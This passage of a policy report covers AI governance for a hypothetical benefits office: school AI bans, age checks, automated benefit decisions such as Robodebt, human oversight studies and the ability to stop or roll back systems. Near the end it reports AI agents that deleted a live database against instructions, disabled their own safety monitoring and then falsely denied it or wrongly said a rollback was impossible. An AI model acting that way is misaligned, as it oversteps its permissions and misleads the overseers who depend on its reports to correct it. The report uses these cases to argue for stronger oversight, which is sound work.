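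Under the text Newsom signed, SB 243's special rules for known minors appear to end on 1 January 2027, while most of their replacements begin on 1 July, which seems to leave a six-month gap. During that gap, a company's own escalation trigger may be stricter than the law on several points.

### The school bans in New York City and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026 the two largest US school districts both restricted students' use of generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, compares the two policies:

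| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students under the ban | Those up to grade 8, nearly 600,000 | All, about 378,000 |
| High schools | Limited, supervised use | No use |
| Length | The 2026–27 school year | The 2026–27 school year |

The New York ban starts with the city's programme for two-year-olds. It covers two-thirds of the system's students, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The school system also bans companion chatbots in every grade, MeriTalk SLG reports. High schools can apply to join one of five centrally approved pilots, and officials consider each application separately. Students with disabilities keep the assistive technology in their individual plans.

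The Los Angeles school district previously let students aged 13 or over use approved tools after they completed lessons on digital citizenship (Merod, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*, 2026). The district now blocks generative AI on the laptops and tablets it issues. LAist reports that the announcement surprised the school board (*LAUSD students barred from AI use*, 2026).

New York's earlier draft guidance, from March 2026, was closer to a risk matrix. It sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green, and Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs* lists the uses it prohibited. Mills Rodrigo reports that nearly all student use was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. The draft therefore sent decisions about children down to staff with little time to investigate a product. Parents objected strongly, and the chancellor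 admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". The high-school pilots are closer to escalation, because the central office selects the tools and decides which schools may use them.

These bans may not last or work well. Both districts blocked ChatGPT around the start of 2023, and New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it by May. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, considers a ban very hard to enforce technically because companies are building AI into so many other tools. A block on school laptops also cannot protect a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot on a phone at night. The bans are better suited to protecting schoolwork than to preventing the harms alleged in the lawsuits.

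### When a trigger always applies

A general-purpose chatbot will always reach some children and some adults in crisis, so a trigger based on their presence would apply to every version of every such product. Gomez and colleagues found this problem when they tested a set of escalation rules on ten AI incidents. A rule triggered by the presence of a continuous, widespread harm always applies and soon becomes meaningless, but ignoring the harm means missing a serious risk.

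Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate, severity or distribution of a harm changes abnormally. Banks similarly tolerate a certain level of fraud losses and investigate when losses exceed it. Suppose a homework chatbot produces about 20 worrying conversations a week, and the board asks to review the case again if the weekly count reaches 35. If the underlying rate stayed the same, chance alone would trigger a review less than once in ten years.

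This works only after a first review, because twenty worrying conversations a week might already be too many, and a rule triggered only by change would not flag them. The board should therefore judge the starting level, then leave routine updates to the project team until the number passes the limit. This answers most of the objection, because a trigger that applies to every chatbot then requires one full review per product rather than one per update.

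### Age checks and personal data

An operator that protects children by age has to learn something about the age of every user, including adults. Eichen and Leong describe how California tries to limit what operators learn. Under a separate law, the phone's operating system collects the user's age once and tells each app only whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult, so the app never needs the date of birth.

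There may be no such signal on the open web. For those cases, California has proposed rules that would allow an operator to estimate a user's age from their face, check an identity document, or use a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether the user is a minor. A user's own statement would not be enough. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public.

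Age estimates err in both directions. If a system mistakes 5% of adults for children, 50,000 of a chatbot's million adult users will have to accept a child's limits or prove their age. Some would have to send a photograph or passport to a company that already holds their private conversations. Children mistaken for adults lose the protections altogether.

California lets an operator avoid age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children. But the default settings then stay in place until the operator actually knows that a user is an adult, so adults who want more than two hours a day would still have to show that they are adults. That seems reasonable for a companion app but not for a tool that people use all day at work.

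### What exclusion costs children

Children also lose something when a company or school shuts them out. Some experts at the London meeting warned that broad restrictions could violate children's rights to expression and association, or leave them unprepared for a world full of AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected similarly to another California law of September 2026, which restricts "addictive" social media features for under-16s. It said the law would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences".

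It is hard to tell how much learning students lost because of the school bans. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes the research as mixed, with some studies finding that AI tutors help and others linking AI-assisted essays to weaker critical thinking. The loss probably depends on what students used the software for. A child who had it explain fractions a second time may have lost more than one who had it write the homework.

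A team may exclude children to avoid the review, though the escalation trigger itself excludes no one. Adam's Law creates the same incentive, because an operator that keeps children out avoids nearly all of the law's duties. The benefits office should therefore also send the board any decision to bar children from a service they already use. A 17-year-old who cares for a disabled parent may need the office's chatbot more than most adults do.

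### Triggers based on features

A trigger could instead depend on whether the system acts as a companion, produces sexual or romantic content, remembers personal conversations, sends unprompted messages to bring users back, or gives advice on mental health. Staff can check most of these from the design without knowing users' ages. The New York ban on companion chatbots works this way, as do many of the limits in Adam's Law.

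A feature trigger distinguishes a companion app from a spelling game far better than asking whether children use them. It works less well for general-purpose chatbots, because a user can turn one into a companion by treating it as one. Adam's Law covers such chatbots for that reason, and 0.15% of users may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, which suggests that this happens often. A feature trigger also misses the Danish maltreatment model and the payment system, which can change a child's life but have none of these features.

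The benefits office could therefore combine the tests. A system would go to the board if any of these is true:

- The office or its supplier designed it for people under 18.
- It deals directly with the public and has one of the listed features.
- It informs a decision about a child, or about the income, home or care of a household with children.

The second condition doesn't specify an age because it also has to cover adults in crisis. An age check that can find a 15-year-old would miss a man who lost his job on Monday and has been talking to a chatbot every night since.

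## Fully automated decisions with serious consequences

A system meets the fifth condition on the benefits office's list if its decisions are both consequential and fully automated. A decision is consequential if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as on their work, credit, housing, benefits or liberty. It is fully automated if it takes effect before a person with the power to change it has properly considered the case. A spam filter's decisions are fully automated but not usually consequential.

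The amount of money at stake is a poor guide to how serious a decision's consequences are. A claimant with savings might hardly notice a two-week delay in a $400 payment, while another would miss the rent. The office can't tell in advance whose payment the system will delay, so it should judge the decision by its effect on those with the least to fall back on. Whether a decision is fully automated is harder to establish, because nearly every organisation can find someone to sign it off.

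### Systems that settle a case before anyone signs

From 2015 to 2020 the UK Home Office used software to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. When campaigners challenged it, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". But officials examined high-risk applicants more closely. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated*, adds that applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were more likely to be refused. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

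Palmiotto sorts such systems by what they contribute to a decision that a person formally makes:

| Use | Example | What the output can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The UK matched residents' applications under its post-Brexit settlement scheme to caseworkers by skill and experience | Who reads the case, and sometimes how soon |
| Suspicion | A UK tool rates couples who register to marry as green or red, to find sham marriages | Whether officials interview the couple, visit their home or delay the wedding by up to 70 days |
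| Evidence | Canadian officials used a facial recognition match to argue that two Somali refugees were really Kenyan | Whether the decision-maker believes the person |

Ranking software can fully automate a decision for some people but not others. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications. The decision is fully automated for the other 450 applicants because no person considers their applications, even though the recruiter signs all the rejection letters.

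An organisation can also automate only the favourable decisions. Norway's immigration directorate lets software approve some residence and citizenship applications, and a caseworker handles any it does not approve. The benefits office could let its system renew payments automatically but never suspend them. That would remove most of the danger, though a claimant may later have to repay a payment renewed by mistake.

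### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The article allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

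If the benefits office were in the EU, it would almost certainly need a law allowing it to fully automate these decisions. It has no contract with claimants, and people who need the money to eat are hardly free to refuse consent.

A decision can count as "solely" automated even if a human was involved. According to Palmiotto, European regulators ask whether the involvement was meaningful. The reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. National regulators also look at training, reporting lines and chains of approval.

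The leading case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The CJEU held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The CJEU also reasoned that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

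The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by buying a score. If the benefits office's caseworkers suspended 98 of every 100 people its supplier flagged, the flag would probably count as a decision, but this would be much less clear if they suspended 60. Palmiotto regards SCHUFA as an easy case because the evidence showed that the bank exercised no real discretion, and expects the test to be hard to apply elsewhere.

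The EU is revising the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise text from April, keeps the prohibition but loosens the contract exception, so that a company could rely on it even if a person could have made the same decision. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October, but the European Parliament had yet to settle its own.

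### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply an explanation the system could use, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

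That arithmetic fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. The tax record shows $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight over the year. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above $150, the software would calculate an overpayment of (500 − 150) × 0.5 = $175 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a debt of $2,275, although the person owes nothing.

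The government conceded in November 2019 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

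The central error was a policy that would have produced the same false debts if clerks had applied it by hand. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method had no proper legal basis. Automation greatly increased the scale of the error. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year, but by late 2016 the department was sending roughly that many letters a week. Automation also removed the employee who might have phoned an employer to ask when someone had worked, and left claimants to find payslips that were sometimes years old.

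From 2017, tribunal members hearing appeals ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a judgment could have settled the law, and it kept using the method on everyone else.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay years of childcare benefits. Many fell into debt and poverty. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

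Palmiotto also reports that the authorities took more than 1,000 children from their homes, and attributes the removals to the accusations. That attribution is doubtful, because Statistics Netherlands compared the families with similar ones and found no sign that the affair had made child protection measures more likely for most of them.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in 2021 that staff were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had to look for something wrong without knowing what. The country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million that year for its discriminatory use of nationality data.

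Policy caused more of the harm in the Dutch case than in the Australian one. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing, so if a parent received €12,000 and could not prove they had contributed €300, it could demand the full €12,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Many of the worst cases began without the model, when a fraud team stopped payments to all the parents who used a childcare agency it suspected. Without software, the authority would still have ruined parents over small mistakes, though it might have picked different parents.

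Automation can shape policy. Human Rights Watch's *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* describes how the UK calculates Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, from the wages someone receives in a calendar month. People with two paydays in one month can appear to earn twice their usual wage and lose much of their benefit. The government chose this method partly because it was easier to automate. A board reviewing such a system therefore needs to see the rule the software applies as well as the software's error rate, because software can apply a flawed rule correctly, as Robodebt's did.

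### What experiments show about adding a person

The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper *TechDispatch* (2025) warns that having a person check each decision "does not inherently ensure better outcomes" and should not serve to deflect responsibility for what the system does.

The largest recent test comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received recommendations from a fair system and others from one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases and were no more likely to reject it when it came from the discriminatory system.

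Participants tended to accept suggestions that matched their own preferences. Some overrode the fair system in ways that reintroduced discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Discrimination is a pattern across many cases, so a reviewer who sees one case at a time can miss it. No single file would show the payment system's higher error rate for disabled claimants, so the office can't rely on caseworkers' reviews in place of the test on 2,000 past cases.

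Reviewers also miss obvious mistakes. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

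In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such oversight. He found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. Walter similarly recommends relying on human overseers only where evidence shows they prevent harm in that kind of case.

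#### The child-welfare trial

One field trial had much better results. The trial, described in *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), covered 4,681 children in a US county where teams of about six social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to end up in foster care. Staff did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

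Among children whose teams had access to the score, hospital visits for injuries fell by 29%, or 6 percentage points, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income fell by half. These teams also no longer investigated low-risk Black children more often than other low-risk children.

Staff used more than the score to get these results. Meeting notes suggest that, because the tool had already summarised each family's history, they paid more attention to what it left out, such as the new allegation and which adult had custody. They knew what the score did and didn't include, and had helped to design the tool.

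The trial is strong evidence that an algorithm can help people, but weaker evidence that people improve an algorithm, because no group of children had their cases decided by the score alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best the score could have done alone. Staff with the tool did better on harm, but the estimate is imprecise. The comparison on fairness was clearer, since the algorithm alone would have created disparities for Hispanic and low-income children that staff avoided.

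The social workers also discussed each case as a group, using records the score did not cover, and could reach any conclusion. A caseworker who sees only a red flag and a "confirm" button has no other information to check the flag against.

### Fifty seconds a case

Suppose the benefits office runs its payment system over 40,000 claimants' records every day, and the system flags 5% of them. Four caseworkers each spend seven hours a day reviewing the flags. Together they have 4 × 7 × 3,600 = 100,800 seconds for 2,000 flags, or about 50 seconds each if they take no breaks. That is enough time to open a file and read the flag, but not to call the claimant.

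If a proper check takes ten minutes, the four caseworkers can check 168 cases a day. To review all 2,000, the office would need 48 caseworkers. It could instead have the system flag only the 168 strongest cases a day, or let the rest lead to a letter but never a suspension.

So "a caseworker approves every suspension" is too weak a test of whether the office has avoided full automation. The office should treat the system as fully automated unless the project team can show in writing that all of these are true:

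- Reviewers have enough time. The team divides the working hours by the expected number of cases and compares the result with how long a careful check takes.
- They can see the underlying records and the reason for the flag, and can obtain what is missing, for instance by contacting the claimant.
- They can disagree without asking permission or missing a target, and the software lets them. In France in 2021, a caseworker told a woman that her supposed €1,400 debt was a software error, Human Rights Watch reports, but could not correct it in the system.
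- The claimant can appeal to someone new, in plain language, before the money stops or soon enough to pay the rent.

The EDPS lists two of these among organisations' mistaken assumptions: that human operators have the authority to decide, and that they have a workable way to override the system.

An appeal needs to help correct the system as well as the individual decision. In Australia, each successful claimant got a correction, but the method stayed in use. The office should count appeals by cause and send the system back to the board if the same error keeps appearing. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that the decisions are right, since people who are ill, ashamed or unable to understand the letter may go without the money instead of appealing.

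The office can also measure whether its reviewers notice mistakes. Suppose it adds 50 flags that it knows to be wrong to a month's work, and the caseworkers catch 20, or 40%. If 1% of the system's 2,000 daily flags are wrong, then 20 claimants are wrongly flagged each day, and about 12 of them would lose their payments despite the review. The share of flags that caseworkers reject is less informative, because a rejection rate of 1% could mean either that the system is excellent or that caseworkers are approving flags without reading them.

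### The UK's relaxation and California's rules

The UK has moved from a general prohibition towards safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by automated means if it tells people and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

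A decision counts as solely automated in the UK if there is no "meaningful human involvement". As in the EU, the classification depends on how regulators and courts interpret "meaningful". An EU organisation that wrongly treats its human review as meaningful may have made thousands of prohibited decisions. The same mistake has smaller consequences in the UK, because the organisation has usually left out safeguards that it could add.

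California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses that already use the technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must give notice before it uses the technology and explain the outcome on request. It must also let people opt out unless an exception applies, for example if it lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules apply to businesses, not public bodies, so they would not cover a city benefits office.

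A Californian business falls outside these rules if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. This standard is more exact than "meaningful" and matches much of the test above. It sets no minimum time, though a caseworker could hardly do this analysis in 50 seconds.

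All these laws give organisations an incentive to add a person to the process, and a reviewer who agrees quickly costs the least. An office's own trigger will create the same incentive if the project team can avoid it by adding a reviewer, so someone outside the team should judge whether the review is real. The AI Act avoids this problem when it classifies systems, because human involvement doesn't take a system off its high-risk list. The European Commission's example is software that flags benefit claims for fraud checks, which is high-risk even though a case handler then takes over.

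### The argument that machines are more consistent

Human decisions vary a good deal. In the study of mental health replies described earlier, three trained psychiatrists barely agreed on which replies were harmful. Two caseworkers may treat the same missed appointment differently, and one of them may be harsher on some days than on others. Software without a random element gives the same answer to the same facts every time.

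Automation may also lead to better decisions. In "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to simulate an algorithm making bail decisions. They estimated that it could reduce crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. These are simulated results, and judges may have had aims other than preventing crime. Still, they suggest that leaving a decision to people can do serious harm that nobody notices.

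Applying a rule consistently helps only if the rule is sound. Robodebt went wrong because it treated everyone with irregular income the same way. A bad rule in software reaches every claimant within a week, far more people than one bad caseworker can harm. But an auditor can find that error once and correct it for everyone, which is much harder with the scattered mistakes of 40 caseworkers.

The argument is strongest where the rule is exact and the facts are reliable. If the law grants a pension at 67 and the birth record is accurate, a reviewer adds delay and may introduce a typing error. The argument is much weaker for the payment system, which predicts whether someone is still entitled from records that may be out of date or may not include a claimant's good explanation.

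An escalation trigger can accommodate this argument because it sends the system to the board, rather than each decision it makes. The board might approve full automation of pension renewals after one careful review. For suspensions, it could compare the cost of 48 caseworkers with that of an openly automated process that gives claimants three weeks' warning, a staffed telephone line, and payment until any appeal is over. The automated process could well protect claimants better than four people with 50 seconds a case, and the office could not pretend that a caseworker had made the decision.

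## Systems that cannot be stopped or rolled back

If the board lets software suspend payments without a caseworker, it relies on staff to notice when the system goes wrong, halt it and give people their money back. The last condition on the benefits office's list applies when they can't. People often reduce this to whether a system has an off switch, but the office needs four different abilities, and it can easily have one without the others:

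| Ability | What staff do | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halt all further suspensions | Claimants already suspended still have no money |
| Override | Cancel one claimant's suspension | The system goes on suspending others |
| Rollback | Return the model and the payment records to their state before the fault | Claimants have already missed payments |
| Repair | Send back pay, refund bank charges, write to landlords | Some losses, such as a tenancy, may be permanent |

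Properly reviewing individual decisions lets the office override them, but a caseworker who cancels 30 wrong suspensions a day can't keep up with a fault that causes 300. Rollback is also easy to overestimate. Engineers usually keep every earlier version of their code, so an engineer asked "Can you roll the system back?" on a form may honestly answer yes without considering the payment records.

### Four layers of reversibility

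Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, divide recovery from an AI incident into four layers:

- Containment: can anyone halt the process that is doing the harm? Staff can usually tell within hours.
- Control: can the responsible organisation direct, change or shut down the system again? This may take days or weeks to establish.
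- Technical state: can engineers recover the model, the data and the system's earlier behaviour? This may take weeks or months.
- Societal state: can institutions, markets and public trust return to what they were? Nobody may know for years.

An organisation can succeed at one layer and fail at the next. Suppose the office contains the harm by cutting the payment system's link to the bank, so that no more claimants lose money. If the supplier has gone bankrupt and nobody else can log in to change the model, the office has still lost control of it.

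For each layer, Gomez and colleagues define D as the share of the earlier state that nobody can recover, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). Nobody knows D early in an incident, so they base escalation on the highest value that fits the first reports and revise that value as evidence arrives. If the organisation cannot regain control, they set D to 1 for the technical and societal layers, because they treat control as a precondition for recovery in both.

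That rule seems too strict for ordinary software. The benefits office could scrap a model it no longer controlled, restore the payment records from a backup and return to manual checks. The rule makes more sense when copies of a model keep running on other people's computers.

An average value of D can also fail to show how the loss is spread across claimants. If 500 claimants are wrongly suspended and D is 0.1, each may have lost a tenth of what was at stake, or 50 may have lost everything and 450 nothing. The office should check the worst outcome for any single claimant as well as the average.

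In one example from Gomez and colleagues, Russian state-sponsored websites publish about 3.6 million articles a year, and AI chatbots have repeated the sites' false claims as fact. A developer can block a website, but nobody controls all the models that have learned from it, and removing its influence might mean retraining them. Where full recovery costs too much, Gomez and colleagues suggest that governments could agree on a "target state" short of that, as regulators do when they accept some remaining pollution on land meant for industrial use. The benefits office often couldn't get an evicted family's tenancy back, so it could aim to find them a comparable home nearby and record what they had still lost.

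### The value of being able to undo a decision

Suppose that deploying a system gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2, in whatever unit the office uses for benefits and harms. Its expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Now suppose staff can reverse a failure, so that it costs only 3:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4

The ability to undo the failure is therefore worth 5.4, and the office should be willing to pay up to that much for it.

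A likelihood × severity score doesn't show this value. The likelihood of failure is 0.2 in both cases, and staff may give both the same severity rating if the form asks only how bad a failure would be. Assessors who follow the United Nations guide would lower the severity rating for a harm they can put right. But nobody could tell from a drop from 4 to 3 that a working rollback is worth more than twice as much as the whole project without one.

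The figure of 5.4 holds only if staff always notice the failure in time. If they notice it in only 60% of cases and otherwise lose the full 30, the ability to roll back is worth 0.6 × 5.4 = 3.24. The office can therefore increase the value of a rollback by improving its monitoring.

#### Waiting and learning

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published the classic argument about irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on wild land. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) summarises the result. If an all-or-nothing investment is irreversible and has uncertain benefits, and the investor may learn more later, there is a case for delay even if waiting has a cost. Economists call the value of the information gained by waiting the quasi-option value.

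In the example above, suppose a six-month trial would show for certain whether the system will fail. The office would launch only if the trial went well, so the plan is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 2 for launching at once. The office would go without the system's benefits during the trial, but the trial is still worthwhile unless the delay reduces the gain of 10 by more than 7.5. If the gain fell to 2.5, the plan would be worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, the same as launching at once.

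If the office can instead reverse a failure at a loss of 3, launching at once is worth 7.4. The trial is then a mistake if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 0.75, because 0.8 × 9.25 = 7.4. The office can justify ten times as much delay for the irreversible system. This is a good reason for an escalation trigger, since a senior reviewer can order a trial that a project lead with a deadline would probably skip.

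The argument for waiting holds only if something can be learned in the meantime. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost–benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Waiting three months for a board meeting with no test running therefore brings the harms of delay without the benefits. The value of waiting may also be modest. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the chapter describes, quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The benefits office still needs to estimate its error rate.

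Few offices face an all-or-nothing choice. An office with 40,000 claimants, for example, can start with 2,000. Some economists found that the case for caution can fail when people choose how much to invest, not just whether to. Narain and colleagues reply that the case for caution holds much more widely than those results suggest, and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. For the benefits office, starting small also lets staff learn from live cases while limiting how many people the office might have to compensate.

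#### Two meanings of "irreversible"

Every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only forwards. Sunstein (2008) raises this objection in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* and applies it to delay as well. If a government postpones an oil project for five years, people can never regain the use of that oil during those years.

Sunstein concludes that people who worry about irreversible harm usually either want to keep their options open while they learn more, as in the calculation above, or fear losing something that nothing else can replace, such as a species. The calculation handles such irreplaceable losses poorly because it measures everything on one scale.

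### Article 14, NIST and M-25-21

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

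The EU AI Act treats stopping a system and overriding it as separate abilities. It covers rollback and repair less fully, because reversing an output, such as a decision to suspend payments, does not by itself return rent money lost as a result. These duties don't apply to systems listed in Annex III until December 2027.

NIST's voluntary framework, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, similarly advises organisations to have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes don't match their intended use. Staff should also know who is responsible for doing so. The three verbs suggest useful degrees of intervention. The benefits office could supersede the system with manual checks, disengage it by leaving it running but not acting on its flags, or deactivate it completely.

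Vought's M-25-21 requires federal agencies to have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency that has never built fail-safes might use that as an excuse not to build one.

None of these texts sets a maximum time for stopping a system or requires senior review of a system that cannot be stopped. Gomez and colleagues describe a more exact rule in DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. A bank must set and test two targets for its critical systems. The recovery time objective limits how long a service may be down, and the recovery point objective limits how much recent data the bank may lose. Both targets cover the bank's own systems, so a bank could meet them while a customer who missed a house purchase received no remedy.

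### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Ordinary trading software, not AI, caused the loss, but the case shows how badly an improvised attempt to stop a system can go.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in an order of October 2013. A technician had copied new code to only seven of Knight's eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function that didn't stop when it had bought or sold enough. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

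Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, the technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They then tried to roll back the system by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders sent to those servers then activated the old function too, and the losses grew.

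Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected it to any control that could block orders. It also lacked adequate emergency procedures for staff. The exchange cancelled trades in only a few of the stocks, and within days Knight needed a $400 million rescue. Engineers could correct the software in an afternoon, but the other parties to the trades had no duty to return the money.

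A severity trigger might have sent the launch to an executive, but the review could have made a difference only if the executive had asked how trading would be stopped. The executive could sensibly have asked who could disconnect the firm from the market, and at what loss they should do it without waiting for a diagnosis.

### The deletion of a live database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI coding agent from the software company Replit. As Fortune reported that month, the agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. The agent then gave the false answer that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

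A plain-language instruction is a weak way to stop an AI system because the system may not follow it. Restricting the agent's permissions would have been much stronger, since an agent without write access to a database can't delete it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

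The agent's false answer also shows why staff should test a rollback themselves instead of asking the system about it. If Lemkin had believed the answer, a reversible failure would have become permanent. This is one customer's experience, so it doesn't show how often agents do this. The harm was small because a working backup existed.

### OpenAI's disclosures about its agents

Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. ABC News's "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026) describes two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in completing their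 tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so the cases don't show how often such failures happen. But they do weaken the common assumption that a stop function is enough by itself. Staff stop a system when their monitoring shows a problem, so a stop function is of little use if the system can change the monitoring. An organisation that runs agents should therefore keep both the monitoring and the stop function outside the agents' permissions, and have someone compare the agents' reports with an independent record.

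Late discovery also makes repair harder. Information Age reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. In a worse breach, the same delay would have left people unable to protect themselves for three months, and a rollback could not have undone the exposure of their data.

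Gomez and colleagues propose sending a case to senior review immediately if the developer lacks "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" a system, even if the system has not yet harmed anyone. Requiring confirmation is useful because an untested shutdown mechanism then counts as a missing one.

### Evidence that a stop works

The best evidence of whether a system can be stopped is a timed drill. Suppose the benefits office adds invented claimants to its records and, without warning the staff on duty, makes the system suspend them all. The staff notice after 50 minutes, spend 70 minutes finding someone with the authority to halt the system, and take 10 minutes to halt it, for a total of 130 minutes.

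The system processes its 2,000 daily flags at about five a minute, so a real fault that affected every flag would have suspended about 650 payments in 130 minutes. An instant stop button would prevent only 50 of those suspensions. Naming a duty officer who can decide within 5 minutes instead of 70 would prevent 325.

The duty officer needs a deputy for holidays and a written promise that nobody will punish an honest false alarm. Otherwise the officer may do what Knight's staff did and look for the cause while losses grow.

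The office should test its rollback in the same drill. If the last backup is from midnight and the fault began at 2 p.m., restoring the whole database would also erase 14 hours of new claims and changed addresses. A log of every change the system makes would let staff reverse the wrong suspensions and leave the rest alone.

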